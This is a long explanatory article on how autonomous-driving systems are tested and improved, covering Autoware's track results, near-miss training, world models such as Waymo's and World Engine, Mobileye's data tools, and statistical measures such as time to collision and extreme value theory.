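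Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. A single collision was enough to fail a skill, but the car collided in 79% of the tests in which a pedestrian or cyclist crossed away from a crosswalk, and in 71% of those in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. In the skills it passed, it was often too cautious. For example, it overreacted to most of the vehicles that cut in.

Liu and colleagues estimated from the journeys that Autoware would crash roughly once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts and reported this to the developers, who fixed it. The fix shows that independent testing can be useful, although ordinary simulated driving might also have exposed a fault like that.

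A car that crashes as often as Autoware hardly needs importance sampling. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% takes about 30 crashes in plain simulation, which Autoware would have in about 10,000 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 10 million miles. The advantage of steered traffic therefore grows as cars improve, so a safer commercial system would test the method harder. Liu and colleagues did put a Tesla running Full Self-Driving on the track, and it passed on both skills they tried, but this only demonstrated that the test could run on such a car.

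### Near misses as training data

Engineers can also train the car on the failures that a search finds. Training on crashes alone may not work, as Liu and Feng (2022) explain in an earlier version of their paper on rarity. A network learns by comparing actions that turned out badly with actions that turned out well, so it also needs near misses in which the car avoided a crash.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s and can brake at 7 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 7), or about 28.6 m, to stop. If it starts braking 27 m away, it hits the vehicle at nearly 5 m/s. If it starts 30 m away, it stops with 1.4 m to spare. A network trained only on crashes would learn that the situation is dangerous but would have no example of braking early enough. The near miss provides one, and because the car started braking only 3 m earlier than in the crash, the network can learn where the boundary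 between stopping in time and crashing lies.

Near misses are also a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated testing, according to Liu in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). A network can learn from how a vehicle escaped a crash, whether or not near misses on real roads predict serious crashes.

The university's article describes a 2026 study in Nature Communications in which a team led from Michigan trained driving software on both crashes and near misses. The article reports a 90% improvement in safety performance in tests at Mcity, although one caption has "up to 90%". It doesn't state what the percentage measures or what the researchers compared the software with. If it means 90% fewer crashes, the improvement is substantial, but how safe the car becomes depends heavily on its original crash rate. A car that started at Autoware's estimated rate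 of one crash per 330 miles would improve to one per 3,300 miles and would still crash about 100 times as often as a human driver.

Other researchers had already tried a similar idea in *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024), where the car and a simulated opponent learn together. The reward is designed to guide learning whether or not they collide, and the opponent gradually becomes more aggressive. The encounters stayed close to near misses, and the car's abilities improved significantly.

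### The seesaw problem

The Michigan team had another reason to change the training data. Liu describes a "seesaw problem", in which engineers find a fault, train the software on variations of it, and later discover another side of the same fault or a new one. This can happen because the same internal settings control a neural network's behaviour in many situations, so training that improves one response may make another worse.

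Suppose that, per million miles, a car has 10 crashes with vehicles that cut in and is rear-ended 5 times. Engineers train it on cut-ins, and it learns to brake harder. Cut-in crashes fall to 2, but the sudden braking raises rear-end crashes to 12. The engineers have removed 80% of the cut-in crashes, but the total has fallen only from 15 to 14.

This weakens the earlier assumption that developers can fix each surprise once and move on. If they train the network only on the latest failures from a search, they may replace one fault with another. It is safer to mix new failures with old ones and ordinary driving, and to repeat the earlier tests after every update. The team's combination of crashes and near misses may help because it includes examples of behaviour worth keeping. The archived *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"*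 (2024), from the same laboratory, probably belongs to this study, and its title suggests that the aim was to get past the point where such training stops helping.

Another approach is to limit the damage while the network is learning. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that estimates when it can't handle a situation, requests guidance, and learns selectively from rare events. A safety constraint, which the researchers call "fear", is meant to keep new training from making the car less safe. In simulation, the system reduced safety violations while driving about as well as strong alternatives. The real-world tests used a mobile robot, so the evidence that the system works for a car still comes from simulation.

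### Crashes nobody could avoid

Critics object that a search can produce crashes that no driver could have avoided. If a vehicle swerves across the car's path from a metre away, engineers can find nothing to fix, and training on the crash may make the car overly cautious around every vehicle alongside.

Testers can screen out unavoidable collisions by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. If the gap to a slower vehicle is d and the closing speed is v, the car must decelerate at v²/(2d) to avoid hitting it. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a gap of 20 m requires 2.5 m/s², which is easy. A gap of 5 m requires 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. In the lorry tests, the researchers set the limit at 7 m/s². By that measure, four of the nine collisions were unavoidable and five were failures of the planner.

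Liu and colleagues apply a similar limit before the test. For the cut-in tests, they took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the car would have to brake in each possible test. They sorted the tests by how human drivers had braked in similar events, and excluded as "infeasible" any that required harder braking than they had observed. They chose cases from the low-, medium- and high-risk groups, with more from the last. This keeps the tests difficult but the collisions avoidable. However, like the skilled-driver benchmark for preventable collisions, a limit based on human braking may be too lenient for an ADS.

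Whether a crash counts as unavoidable also depends on when the tester measures the gap. A car that has 20 m to stop and does nothing for 1.5 seconds, at the same closing speed, ends up with 5 m. Braking can then no longer prevent the crash, but only because the car waited. An earlier mistake, such as lingering beside a lorry or driving too fast past parked cars, can have the same effect. When Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on the track, they concluded that it needed to do more to stay out of dangerous situations. Testers who discard every crash that was unavoidable in its last second will miss this weakness.

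Some researchers try to control the level of danger during training. Liu, Ci and Xu (2026) report in *Ci Liang Makes Significant Progress in Adaptive Adversarial Training for Autonomous Driving* that a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has developed a method for generating controlled high-risk encounters. Such methods address whether the car could have escaped, but they do not settle whether a real driver would have behaved like the simulated one.

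### Drivers who do not exist

In one crash that Feng and colleagues generated, three vehicles boxed the car in. One cut in from the front right, another moved over from behind on the left, and the third accelerated from behind on the right. Each manoeuvre is ordinary, but three drivers would rarely make them at the same time unless they were cooperating. Training a car to escape such situations might make it needlessly cautious in normal traffic.

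Importance sampling limits how much unrealistic simulated crashes distort estimates of crash rates. If a combination of events is a billion times rarer in real traffic than in the test, each crash it causes counts as a billionth of a crash, so it barely affects the estimate. When engineers are looking for failures, an unrealistic crash can still reveal a real weakness, just as a laboratory may bend a part further than it will ever bend in use. They then have to judge whether the weakness matters.

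The weakness of this reply is that it requires knowing p, the natural probability of each manoeuvre. The estimate depends most on the probabilities of dangerous manoeuvres, which are the hardest to measure because those manoeuvres are rare. The curse of rarity therefore also affects the model of human drivers. If the model makes dangerous cut-ins a third as common as they really are, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be a third of the true rate. Running more tests will not reveal the error, because plain and steered simulation both rely on the same model. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased in the sense that they agree on average with plain simulation, which is a weaker claim than agreement with crash rates on real roads.

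There is some evidence that the models are realistic. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Xintao Yan and colleagues trained a model on traffic at a real roundabout. Their simulated drivers had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality, and the types and severity of the crashes were similar to those in five years of police reports. In the simulated Mcity, Liu and colleagues obtained 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. They also matched the mix of crash types in the city of Ann Arbor, but had no real data on traffic density, speeds and waiting times to compare with the simulation.

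These comparisons are encouraging, particularly the match in crash types, which is less likely to be a coincidence than a match in the total. But they concern crashes between human drivers, and people may behave differently around a robotaxi, for example by cutting in more often once they learn that it always gives way. A stronger test would use simulation to predict a commercial robotaxi's crash rate, then compare the prediction with the robotaxi's record on the road. This was not possible in the Autoware assessment, because Autoware has no comparable record of driverless service.

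A search is also limited to what the simulator contains. Feng and colleagues varied the shape of the road and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather, roadworks and other conditions for later. Their software could not have found the Phoenix collisions unless somebody had added vehicles being towed backwards. Research groups such as OpenDriveLab therefore start from failures in real driving data. OpenDriveLab's World Engine project rebuilds each failure as an editable scene and generates harder variations of it for training.

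## The view that rare cases come from large fleets and generated scenes

Companies with many vehicles say they rely less on people anticipating each danger. If a ladder is lying on a motorway, some car in the fleet will eventually encounter and record it. Where they lack recordings, the companies generate scenes with learned simulators.

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). His reason was the "super long tail of complexity" in the real world. Tesla's customers supply most of the miles by supervising their cars while using Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to Carscoops, they were covering about 29 million miles a day in May 2026.

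In the pessimistic example from Koopman's heavy-tail argument, halving the risk took more than 260 years. At that fleet's 29 million miles a day, it would take only six and a half years. The calculation assumes that the cars detect and report every surprise, and that engineers fix each one the first time.

Tesla passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, but large-scale driverless operation did not immediately follow. The company did not announce its first million unsupervised miles until September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but that figure may include supervised ones (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Electrek doubts that reaching any particular mileage makes autonomy possible, because some data are more useful than others.

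Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo, a competitor, calls the idea of evolving driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". A technical reason for caution is that when a supervising driver takes over, the recording shows how the driver handled the situation, but not what the software would have done next.

### How engineers extract a rare case

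Most recordings are of little use. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Engineers therefore need automatic ways to pick out the useful part. Suppose an aluminium ladder falls from a lorry on a motorway. (The ladder and its numbers are invented, but the steps are typical.)

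The simplest method is a trigger. Each car holds the last few seconds of sensor data in memory and overwrites them unless something unusual happens, such as hard braking, a swerve or a human takeover. When the driver behind the lorry brakes hard, the car saves the ten seconds before and after and uploads them. If cars brake that hard once every 1,000 miles, a fleet covering 29 million miles a day uploads 29,000 clips. Viewing one day's clips at 30 seconds each would take a person about 240 hours, so software has to discard the routine ones first. Hard braking is a useful trigger because it marks clips worth checking, whether or not it predicts crashes.

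The next driver sees the ladder early and steers gently around it, so no trigger fires. A method often called shadow mode can catch this case. The car runs new software in the background on live sensor data, without connecting it to the steering or brakes. The driver moves 1.5 m to the left, the software plans to go straight, and the car logs the disagreement. Many disagreements are harmless, for example when a driver changes lanes to reach an exit. The comparison is also valid for only a few seconds, because after that the software would have driven the car somewhere else, and the recording cannot show what would have happened there.

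Engineers can make a similar comparison afterwards, using recordings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, gave recorded scenes to a driving model and moved a simulated car along the path the model planned, while all the other traffic repeated its recorded movements. Out of roughly 50,000 scenes, they flagged the 5,340 in which the car hit something or left the road. Some could be false alarms. For instance, if the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, a recorded vehicle behind it cannot react and may run into it.

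Uncertainty in the model is another clue. The perception software might label the ladder as debris in one image, as a lane marking in the next, and miss it in a third. Real objects do not change like this, so engineers can search for labels that change between images, though they will still miss cases where the software is confidently wrong.

One clip of a ladder on the road is too little to train on, so engineers next look for similar cases. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems that receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, has built a tool called Meteor for this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) explain in *Driving The Long Tail* that a model trained on both images and text writes about 120 words on each clip and scores it for qualities such as rarity and visibility. The tool also turns each clip, image and object into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated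 so that similar things get similar lists. An engineer can then search millions of hours of driving by typing "ladder on the road" or supplying a picture of one.

Meteor also tests whether a failure is part of a pattern. In an example from Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), a model had missed several hazards on the road. Meteor's hypothesis was that the model gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the surface. The tool retrieves more scenes that fit the hypothesis and runs the model on them. If the model does much worse than usual, Mobileye treats the weakness as real and trains on those scenes. Otherwise it sets the failure aside as a one-off.

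People or larger models then label the ladder in every image. Unlike the car, they can use later images to label earlier ones. At 150 m the ladder is a grey speck that nobody could identify, but three seconds later it is obvious, so they can label the speck correctly too.

Engineers retrain the model on a mixture of rare and ordinary driving so that it doesn't get worse at ordinary driving. For Huawei's driving system, Li and colleagues mixed one million generated clips with five million ordinary ones. Finally, the engineers turn some of the ladder scenes into a permanent regression test, which every later version of the software must pass. They have to keep these scenes out of the training data, or the test will only measure memorization. Huawei runs its permanent collection of more than 10,000 scenarios, each about 20 seconds long, on the computer used in the car. Such tests are necessary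 because retraining can fail, as it did with Waymo's cars around stopped school buses.

### How a world model makes new scenes

Even a large fleet may record only a few dozen ladders, most of them in daylight. Engineers can create more examples by reconstructing a recorded scene. One technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the camera images. An engineer can then move the ladder or drive the simulated car along a different path. The images degrade if the new path strays far from the recorded one, because no camera recorded the scene from there. According to kashyap7x's *World Modeling for Physical AI*, the usable space extends only a few metres around the car.

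A driving world model avoids this limit by generating views the cameras did not record. It is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop in response to the car's actions. During training, engineers add random noise to recorded video, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new scene, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a starting image and the car's planned path. If the car steers left, the ladder shifts to the right in the generated images. According to kashyap7x, the generators from Nvidia, Wayve and Waymo first lay out the traffic and its movements, then produce the matching sensor data.

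In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The images and lidar data have to match, because a scene would be a poor test if the camera image showed a ladder 20 m ahead and the lidar showed an empty road.

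Engineers can control a scene by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and its users, or describing in words the weather, the time of day or a whole new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. In another, the car follows a vehicle with furniture balanced on its roof, a scene similar to the moment before the ladder falls. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

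Waymo mainly argues that most driving simulators learn only from a company's own recordings, whereas Genie 3 adds knowledge of things the fleet has never encountered. This is plausible for appearance, since a network trained on many videos of elephants can probably reproduce what one looks like from a car. It is less clear that it can simulate how an elephant reacts to a car, or what lidar returns from floodwater look like, and Waymo's announcement gives no accuracy measurements.

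A company may also be able to generate a hazard that its cars can't handle. Two months after Waymo showed its generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac, one of its robotaxis drove into real floodwater in San Antonio. Generated floods may have played no part in testing the software that failed, so the incident isn't evidence against the method. But people still have to choose the right scene, notice the failure and fix it.

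### Recordings in which almost nobody crashes

Critics suspect that generators are least reliable for the rare, dangerous cases that engineers most need them to produce. Yang, Chitta and colleagues report in *ReSim* that world models trained only on skilled driving struggle to represent dangerous behaviour. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that training a model to produce likely, realistic futures may suppress the unlikely ones that should change a decision. At a left turn, for example, the crossing is most likely empty, but the driver has to allow for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle.

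*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, identifies a further problem in survivorship bias, the error of learning only from cases that turned out well. Drivers who collect data usually brake or swerve before a conflict becomes a crash, so the recordings contain few dangerous moments, and nearly all of those end safely. If a dataset has 1,000 clips of a car closing fast on a stopped vehicle, and the driver brakes in time in 999 of them, a model could learn that the gap always stops closing, even when the simulated car does not brake.

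The researchers tested this on 100 dashcam videos that ended in a crash. They gave each model an image from shortly before the impact and the path the car actually took, then checked whether the generated video contained a collision. When the image came from half a second before impact, the existing models Vista and GEM generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases, respectively. Often the generated car slowed or stopped despite the path it had been given, or the gap ahead stayed the same. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

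They then trained their own model on about 7,900 clips from a collection of accident videos, most of them showing crashes, and 7,700 clips of routine driving. They weighted errors near other road users more heavily because the background otherwise dominates the training. The new model produced a collision in 86% of the crash cases. It also wrongly produced one in 8% of uneventful clips from the accident collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. No model exceeded 1% on routine footage from another dataset.

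Better predictions also led to better choices. The researchers took 200 difficult scenes in which two driving systems proposed different paths and only one succeeded, then used each world model to predict the results and pick a path. Vista's choices scored 0.637 on a standard driving measure and the new model's scored 0.783, while perfect choices would have scored 0.959. In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart, the new model chose to brake at all 30 moments tested after the dummy began to cross, and Vista chose to brake at nine. Before the crossing, the new model braked too early at three of 30 moments and Vista at none.

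So accident videos can correct much of the bias, but the false alarms matter. The 8% false alarm rate comes from four clips out of 50, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 19%. Even 1% would be high for a car that relied on such predictions to brake. If one moment in 10,000 leads to a crash, a model with a 1% false alarm rate would predict that crash and about 100 others that would not happen. The accident videos also show crashes between human drivers, so they may teach the model little about mistakes that only an automated car would make.

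### World Engine and what its rare scenes added

Li and colleagues begin with recordings of real failures, which makes their scenes less exotic than an elephant but easier to trust. They apply World Engine after a model has learned to imitate human drivers. Researchers call this stage post-training, and its aim, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is good behaviour when the car's own actions affect what happens next. The method has four steps:

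1. Find the recorded scenes in which the driving model fails, using the replay described above.
2. Rebuild each scene with Gaussian splatting.
3. Generate new behaviour for the surrounding traffic, such as a more aggressive cut-in. One scene can yield hundreds of variations.
4. Let the driving model practise in these scenes by reinforcement learning. It earns rewards for safety, comfort and progress, and loses points if it strays too far from its original behaviour.

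They tested the method on nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings. The test used 288 rare scenes, separate from the training data, in which driving models were likely to fail. The car passed a scene if it drove for four simulated seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training | Scenes passed | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
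| Rare recordings | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive rare scenes, without generated traffic behaviour | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Full World Engine method | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The full method cut the number of failed scenes from about 76 to 32. More training on ordinary recordings made the car slightly worse in rare scenes, and the rare recordings alone hardly changed its pass rate. The car evidently needed training in scenes that responded to its actions. The synthetic replays came close to the best pass rate, but the low progress score suggests that the car avoided trouble partly by driving cautiously.

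Li and colleagues say on their project page that the improvement is worth about 14 times more ordinary training data, while their paper also gives a figure of about ten times. Both figures are extrapolations that nobody has checked by training a model on that much data. The base model learned from about 50,000 scenes, and the largest dataset they tried had 103,000.

The team also applied the method to Huawei's production system, which had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5%, which is the figure on the project page and the largest of several improvements. Collisions at intersections fell by 24.1%, those with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%, and those with moving objects in ordinary driving by 13.2%. The last result is reassuring because training on rare cases might have made everyday driving worse.

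The road test is much weaker evidence. The improved system drove about 200 km in Shanghai without human intervention, while the original needed one intervention. That difference could easily be luck over so short a distance. The simulated tests have a weakness too, because the nuPlan model was trained and tested in the same kind of reconstructed world and may have learned some of its quirks.

World Engine also cannot find a type of danger that no car has recorded, and Li and colleagues say its generated pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic than its vehicles. When they repeated the whole process on the smaller nuPlan model to remove the remaining failures, its driving tended to become unstable. This resembles the seesaw problem, in which fixing one fault brings out another. They suspect the model was too small to learn the corrections, but they have not shown that a larger one would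 stay stable.

### Why each extra mile teaches less

Mobileye has one of the largest collections of driving data, yet it argues that "more data is necessary, but not sufficient". *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the mathematical argument. As in Liu and Feng's argument, random pushes from ordinary examples outweigh the useful ones from rare examples. Here the pushes are random because several ways of driving are usually acceptable and the recording shows only one. If a rare case makes up a fraction p of T training examples, the useful pushes total about pT and the random ones about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input.

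The network learns the rare case only when pT is larger than √(T/d), so T must exceed 1/(dp²). A case that is ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as much data, although the fleet would meet it after only ten times as many miles. Halving the share of driving that the network has not learned takes 16 times as much data when the tail of rare cases is moderately heavy, and about 1,000 times as much when it is heavier.

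These figures come from a deliberately simple network. In the proof, the right answer for each rare case is assigned at random, so learning one case doesn't help the network with another. Real driving is easier, because a car that has learned to avoid ladders will probably do better with planks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that large networks are affected even more, but they have not proved it. Li and colleagues did see a similar pattern in experiments, where the gains on rare cases levelled off as they added ordinary data.

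Mobileye's remedy is to separate finding failures from fixing them. Ordinary training reduces the average error, so it gives little weight to a rare scenario even if the car fails in it almost every time. Suppose a million clips include one of a fallen motorcyclist, which the car gets wrong 90% of the time, and 10,000 of merging traffic, which it gets wrong 0.02% of the time. Merging accounts for two expected failures and the motorcyclist for 0.9, so ordinary training puts more weight on merging. In what Mobileye calls scenario boosting, Meteor looks for the scenario with the worst average error across many variations. Here that would be the motorcyclist, so the engineers would train on more examples of it, real or generated. A companion tool, Genario, generates examples with different weather, light and road layouts.

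This is a sensible way to use a large collection, but Mobileye has an interest in promoting it, and its posts don't include failure rates from before and after its use. The rule also ignores how often a scenario occurs. Taken literally, it would give an aeroplane on the road priority over the motorcyclist if the car handled aeroplanes slightly worse, so engineers would still need to weigh exposure and severity.

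It is harder to know how much of the danger comes in patterns that a tool can identify. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua believe that the long tail is "enumerable" with the right tools. But Mobileye deliberately excludes "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they will hardly ever recur. If most of the remaining risk comes from those events, as Koopman fears, neither a larger fleet nor a better search of its recordings will remove it.

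Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, thinks collecting cases is the wrong goal. He told Tech Brew that new situations keep appearing however many a company has collected, and he compares the effort to Pokémon, where players try to catch every creature. He points out that a 16-year-old with a few hours of lessons has seen very little but can reason about a completely new scene. Developers hope that models trained on broad video and text will give cars some of that ability. If they do, a car might avoid the ladder without having seen one on a road before, and the fleet's recordings would be more useful for checking its reasoning than for teaching it each case.

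## Whether near misses predict serious crashes

Engineers can train driving software on near misses whether or not near misses predict crashes. Safety researchers often also want to use the number of near misses to tell whether a road, a driver or a driving system is becoming more dangerous, without waiting for people to die. This works only if a rise in near misses signals a rise in serious crashes of the same kind and from the same cause.

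The kind of near miss matters because the total number can fall while serious crashes become more likely. Suppose a fleet has 9,000 near misses a year in slow queues, where there is one serious crash for every 10,000 near misses, and 1,000 with pedestrians, where there is one for every 100. At those rates, the fleet would have about 11 serious crashes a year. A software update then halves the near misses in queues but raises those with pedestrians to 1,500. Total near misses fall by 40%, but the expected number of serious crashes rises to about 15 a year.

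### From factory accidents to traffic conflicts

The idea that small accidents warn of large ones comes from factories. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in 1931 that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that preventing accidents that cause little or no injury would also prevent some that cause major injuries.

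Critics mainly object that minor and severe accidents often have different causes. A factory that hands out gloves will have fewer cut fingers, but its boiler will be just as likely to explode. A manager who assumed a fixed ratio of minor to major injuries would wrongly conclude that the risk of death had fallen.

Minor and serious road collisions also differ in type. In *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared police-reported collisions in American cities from 2016 to 2020, mostly on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. Nearly three-quarters of the minor collisions were between vehicles. Between 50% and 65% of the serious and fatal collisions involved pedestrians, motorcyclists or fixed objects. Rear-end collisions were much more common among the minor collisions, so preventing rear-end collisions would greatly reduce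 the total number of collisions but save comparatively few lives.

Traffic researchers had good reason to look beyond crashes, because a dangerous junction may go years without enough of them to stand out. In the 1960s, Perkins and Harris of General Motors began counting the brake lights and swerves that marked close encounters at intersections. In 1972, John Hayward proposed that near misses could predict a location's accident rate, according to *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic* (Antonsson, 2024). By the end of the 1980s, the US Federal Highway Administration had published a manual for observers of such encounters. Observing near misses takes less time and money than waiting for crashes and provides details that crash reports leave out, according to *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025).

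Researchers call near misses traffic conflicts, meaning encounters in which road users come so close that they risk colliding if nobody changes speed or direction. In 1987, Christer Hydén arranged traffic events in a pyramid like Heinrich's, with ordinary encounters at the bottom, increasingly severe conflicts above them and accidents at the top. In *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) argue that the pyramid's shape varies by setting. If so, researchers cannot apply the ratio of conflicts to crashes on a motorway to a city junction.

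### Turning a close call into a number

Observers disagree about what counts as close, so researchers usually calculate a surrogate safety measure, a number used as a proxy for crash risk when no crash occurs. The most common is time to collision (TTC), the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car is 20 m behind a slower one and gaining on it at 10 m/s, the TTC is 2 seconds.

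For paths that cross, researchers often use post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving the shared area and the other entering it. It is 1.2 seconds if a cyclist clears a junction 1.2 seconds before a car reaches the same spot. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, point out that this number is available only after the encounter, so it cannot help anyone avoid a collision during that encounter.

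A third measure, hard braking, counts the times a vehicle slows more sharply than some threshold, typically half the acceleration due to gravity, or about 5 m/s². A phone or the car itself can record hard braking without detecting any other road user, so the data are easy to collect but don't show why the vehicle braked.

Time to collision (TTC) can miss an obvious danger. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one 5 m behind the other. The gap is not closing, so the TTC is infinite, which indicates no danger. Then the front car brakes at 7 m/s², and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later. In that second the gap shrinks by 3.5 m and the closing speed reaches 7 m/s. The remaining 1.5 m disappears in another 0.2 seconds. The cars collide at a relative speed of 25 km/h, 1.2 seconds after the front car started braking.

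Very different dangers can also have the same TTC. A car rolling at 1 m/s towards a wall 2 m away has a TTC of 2 seconds, just like the car in the first example, but would barely dent its bumper. Antonsson, whose company Streetscope has developed a rival measure, objects to TTC partly for this reason. Jiao and colleagues note that a TTC of 3 seconds may be dangerous at motorway speeds but normal when a car slows for an urban junction.

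Another objection is that drivers can steer as well as brake. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) proposes measuring the smallest constant acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. With a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking alone requires 2.5 m/s². If the two vehicles' paths overlap by half a metre, moving sideways by that distance in 2 seconds requires 0.25 m/s². If they overlap by 2 m, it requires 1 m/s². The TTC is 2 seconds in both cases, but the collision is much easier to avoid when the overlap is half a metre.

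Researchers who use time to collision (TTC) must still decide how low it has to be for an encounter to count as a near miss. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), they have no agreed threshold except at very low values, and countless encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely. A company that lowers its threshold from 2 seconds to 1.5 will report fewer near misses even if its cars drive exactly as before.

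### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Researchers try to estimate the risk of crashes from near misses using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-200-years flood from 50 years of river levels. The researchers fit a curve to the most extreme events on record and extend it to events more extreme than any recorded. On the road, the extreme events are those with the lowest time to collision (TTC), and a crash is a TTC of zero.

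Researchers commonly use one of two methods. In the first, they divide the recording into blocks, such as separate encounters, and fit a curve to the lowest TTC in each. In the second, they choose a threshold u, keep every encounter with a TTC below it, and measure how far below u each TTC fell. Among these encounters, the usual formula for the chance that the TTC fell more than y seconds below u is (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). A larger σ makes large drops below u more common. The shape of the tail depends on ξ, and when ξ is negative, the TTC can fall only a limited distance below u.

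A crash happens when the TTC falls from u to zero, so y equals u. The chance that a near miss becomes a crash is therefore (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ). Suppose, with invented values, that u is 1.5 seconds, σ is 0.4 and ξ is −0.2. The expression in brackets is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the exponent is 5, so the chance is 0.25^5, or about 1 in 1,000. If ξ is −0.1 instead, the chance is 0.625^10, or about 9 in 1,000.

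| Shape ξ | Near misses with a TTC below 0.75 s, out of 200 | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash | Crashes expected per 2,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 19 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 25 | 9 in 1,000 | 18 |
| 0 | 31 | 24 in 1,000 | 47 |

Small changes in ξ greatly change the predicted number of crashes but are hard to detect in the data. A researcher with 200 near misses would expect 19 to have a TTC below 0.75 seconds if ξ is −0.2, and 25 if it is −0.1. Chance could easily move either count by four or five, so the researcher could not tell which value was right, even though −0.1 predicts nine times as many crashes as −0.2. If ξ is −0.3, the tail ends before TTC reaches zero, so the formula predicts no crashes.

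More near misses make the estimate of ξ more precise, but they cannot confirm that the curve continues in the same way down to a TTC of zero. *Simulating the Unseen* criticises the method for relying on strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify. One assumption is that a crash is a near miss that went a little further. A sleeping driver may hit a stationary lorry without trying to avoid it, and a curve fitted to alert drivers' near misses is of little use for predicting that crash. The method also does not distinguish serious crashes from minor ones, because the TTC reaches zero in a scrape as well as in a fatal collision.

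### Drivers who have more near misses

*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to check whether near misses predict crashes. It used data from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded everyday driving with cameras and sensors fitted to ordinary people's cars. The paper sets two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes. Near misses must have the same or similar causes as crashes, and the frequencies of both must rise and fall together.

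One study analysed 68 crashes and 760 "near-crashes", defined as encounters in which somebody had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid a collision. The researchers could not test directly whether crashes and near-crashes had the same causes, so they compared the factors present in each, such as drowsiness and icy roads. Crashes had 2.04 of these factors on average and near-crashes had 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes.

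Crashes and near-crashes differed most clearly in how drivers reacted. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers took evasive action in all 377 near-crashes but in only five of the 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues do not count the reaction as a risk factor, so they see no obstacle to using near-crashes. The near-crash figure is also partly a matter of definition, because an event without an evasive manoeuvre would not be a near-crash. But drivers usually have a reason for failing to react, such as looking away from the road. If more drivers looked away, crashes could rise without a matching rise in near-crashes.

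The evidence on frequency is stronger. In the study's statistical model, each additional near-crash multiplied a driver's expected number of crashes by 1.23. The expected number during the study was 0.1 for a driver with no near-crashes, about 0.3 for one with five and about 0.8 for one with ten. Near-crashes therefore helped to identify the drivers who were more likely to crash.

However, the number of near-crashes per crash varied with the road surface, the road's curves and slopes, and traffic density. The link between the two counts was weakest across levels of traffic density, so a city that becomes more congested could have many more near misses without a proportionate increase in crashes.

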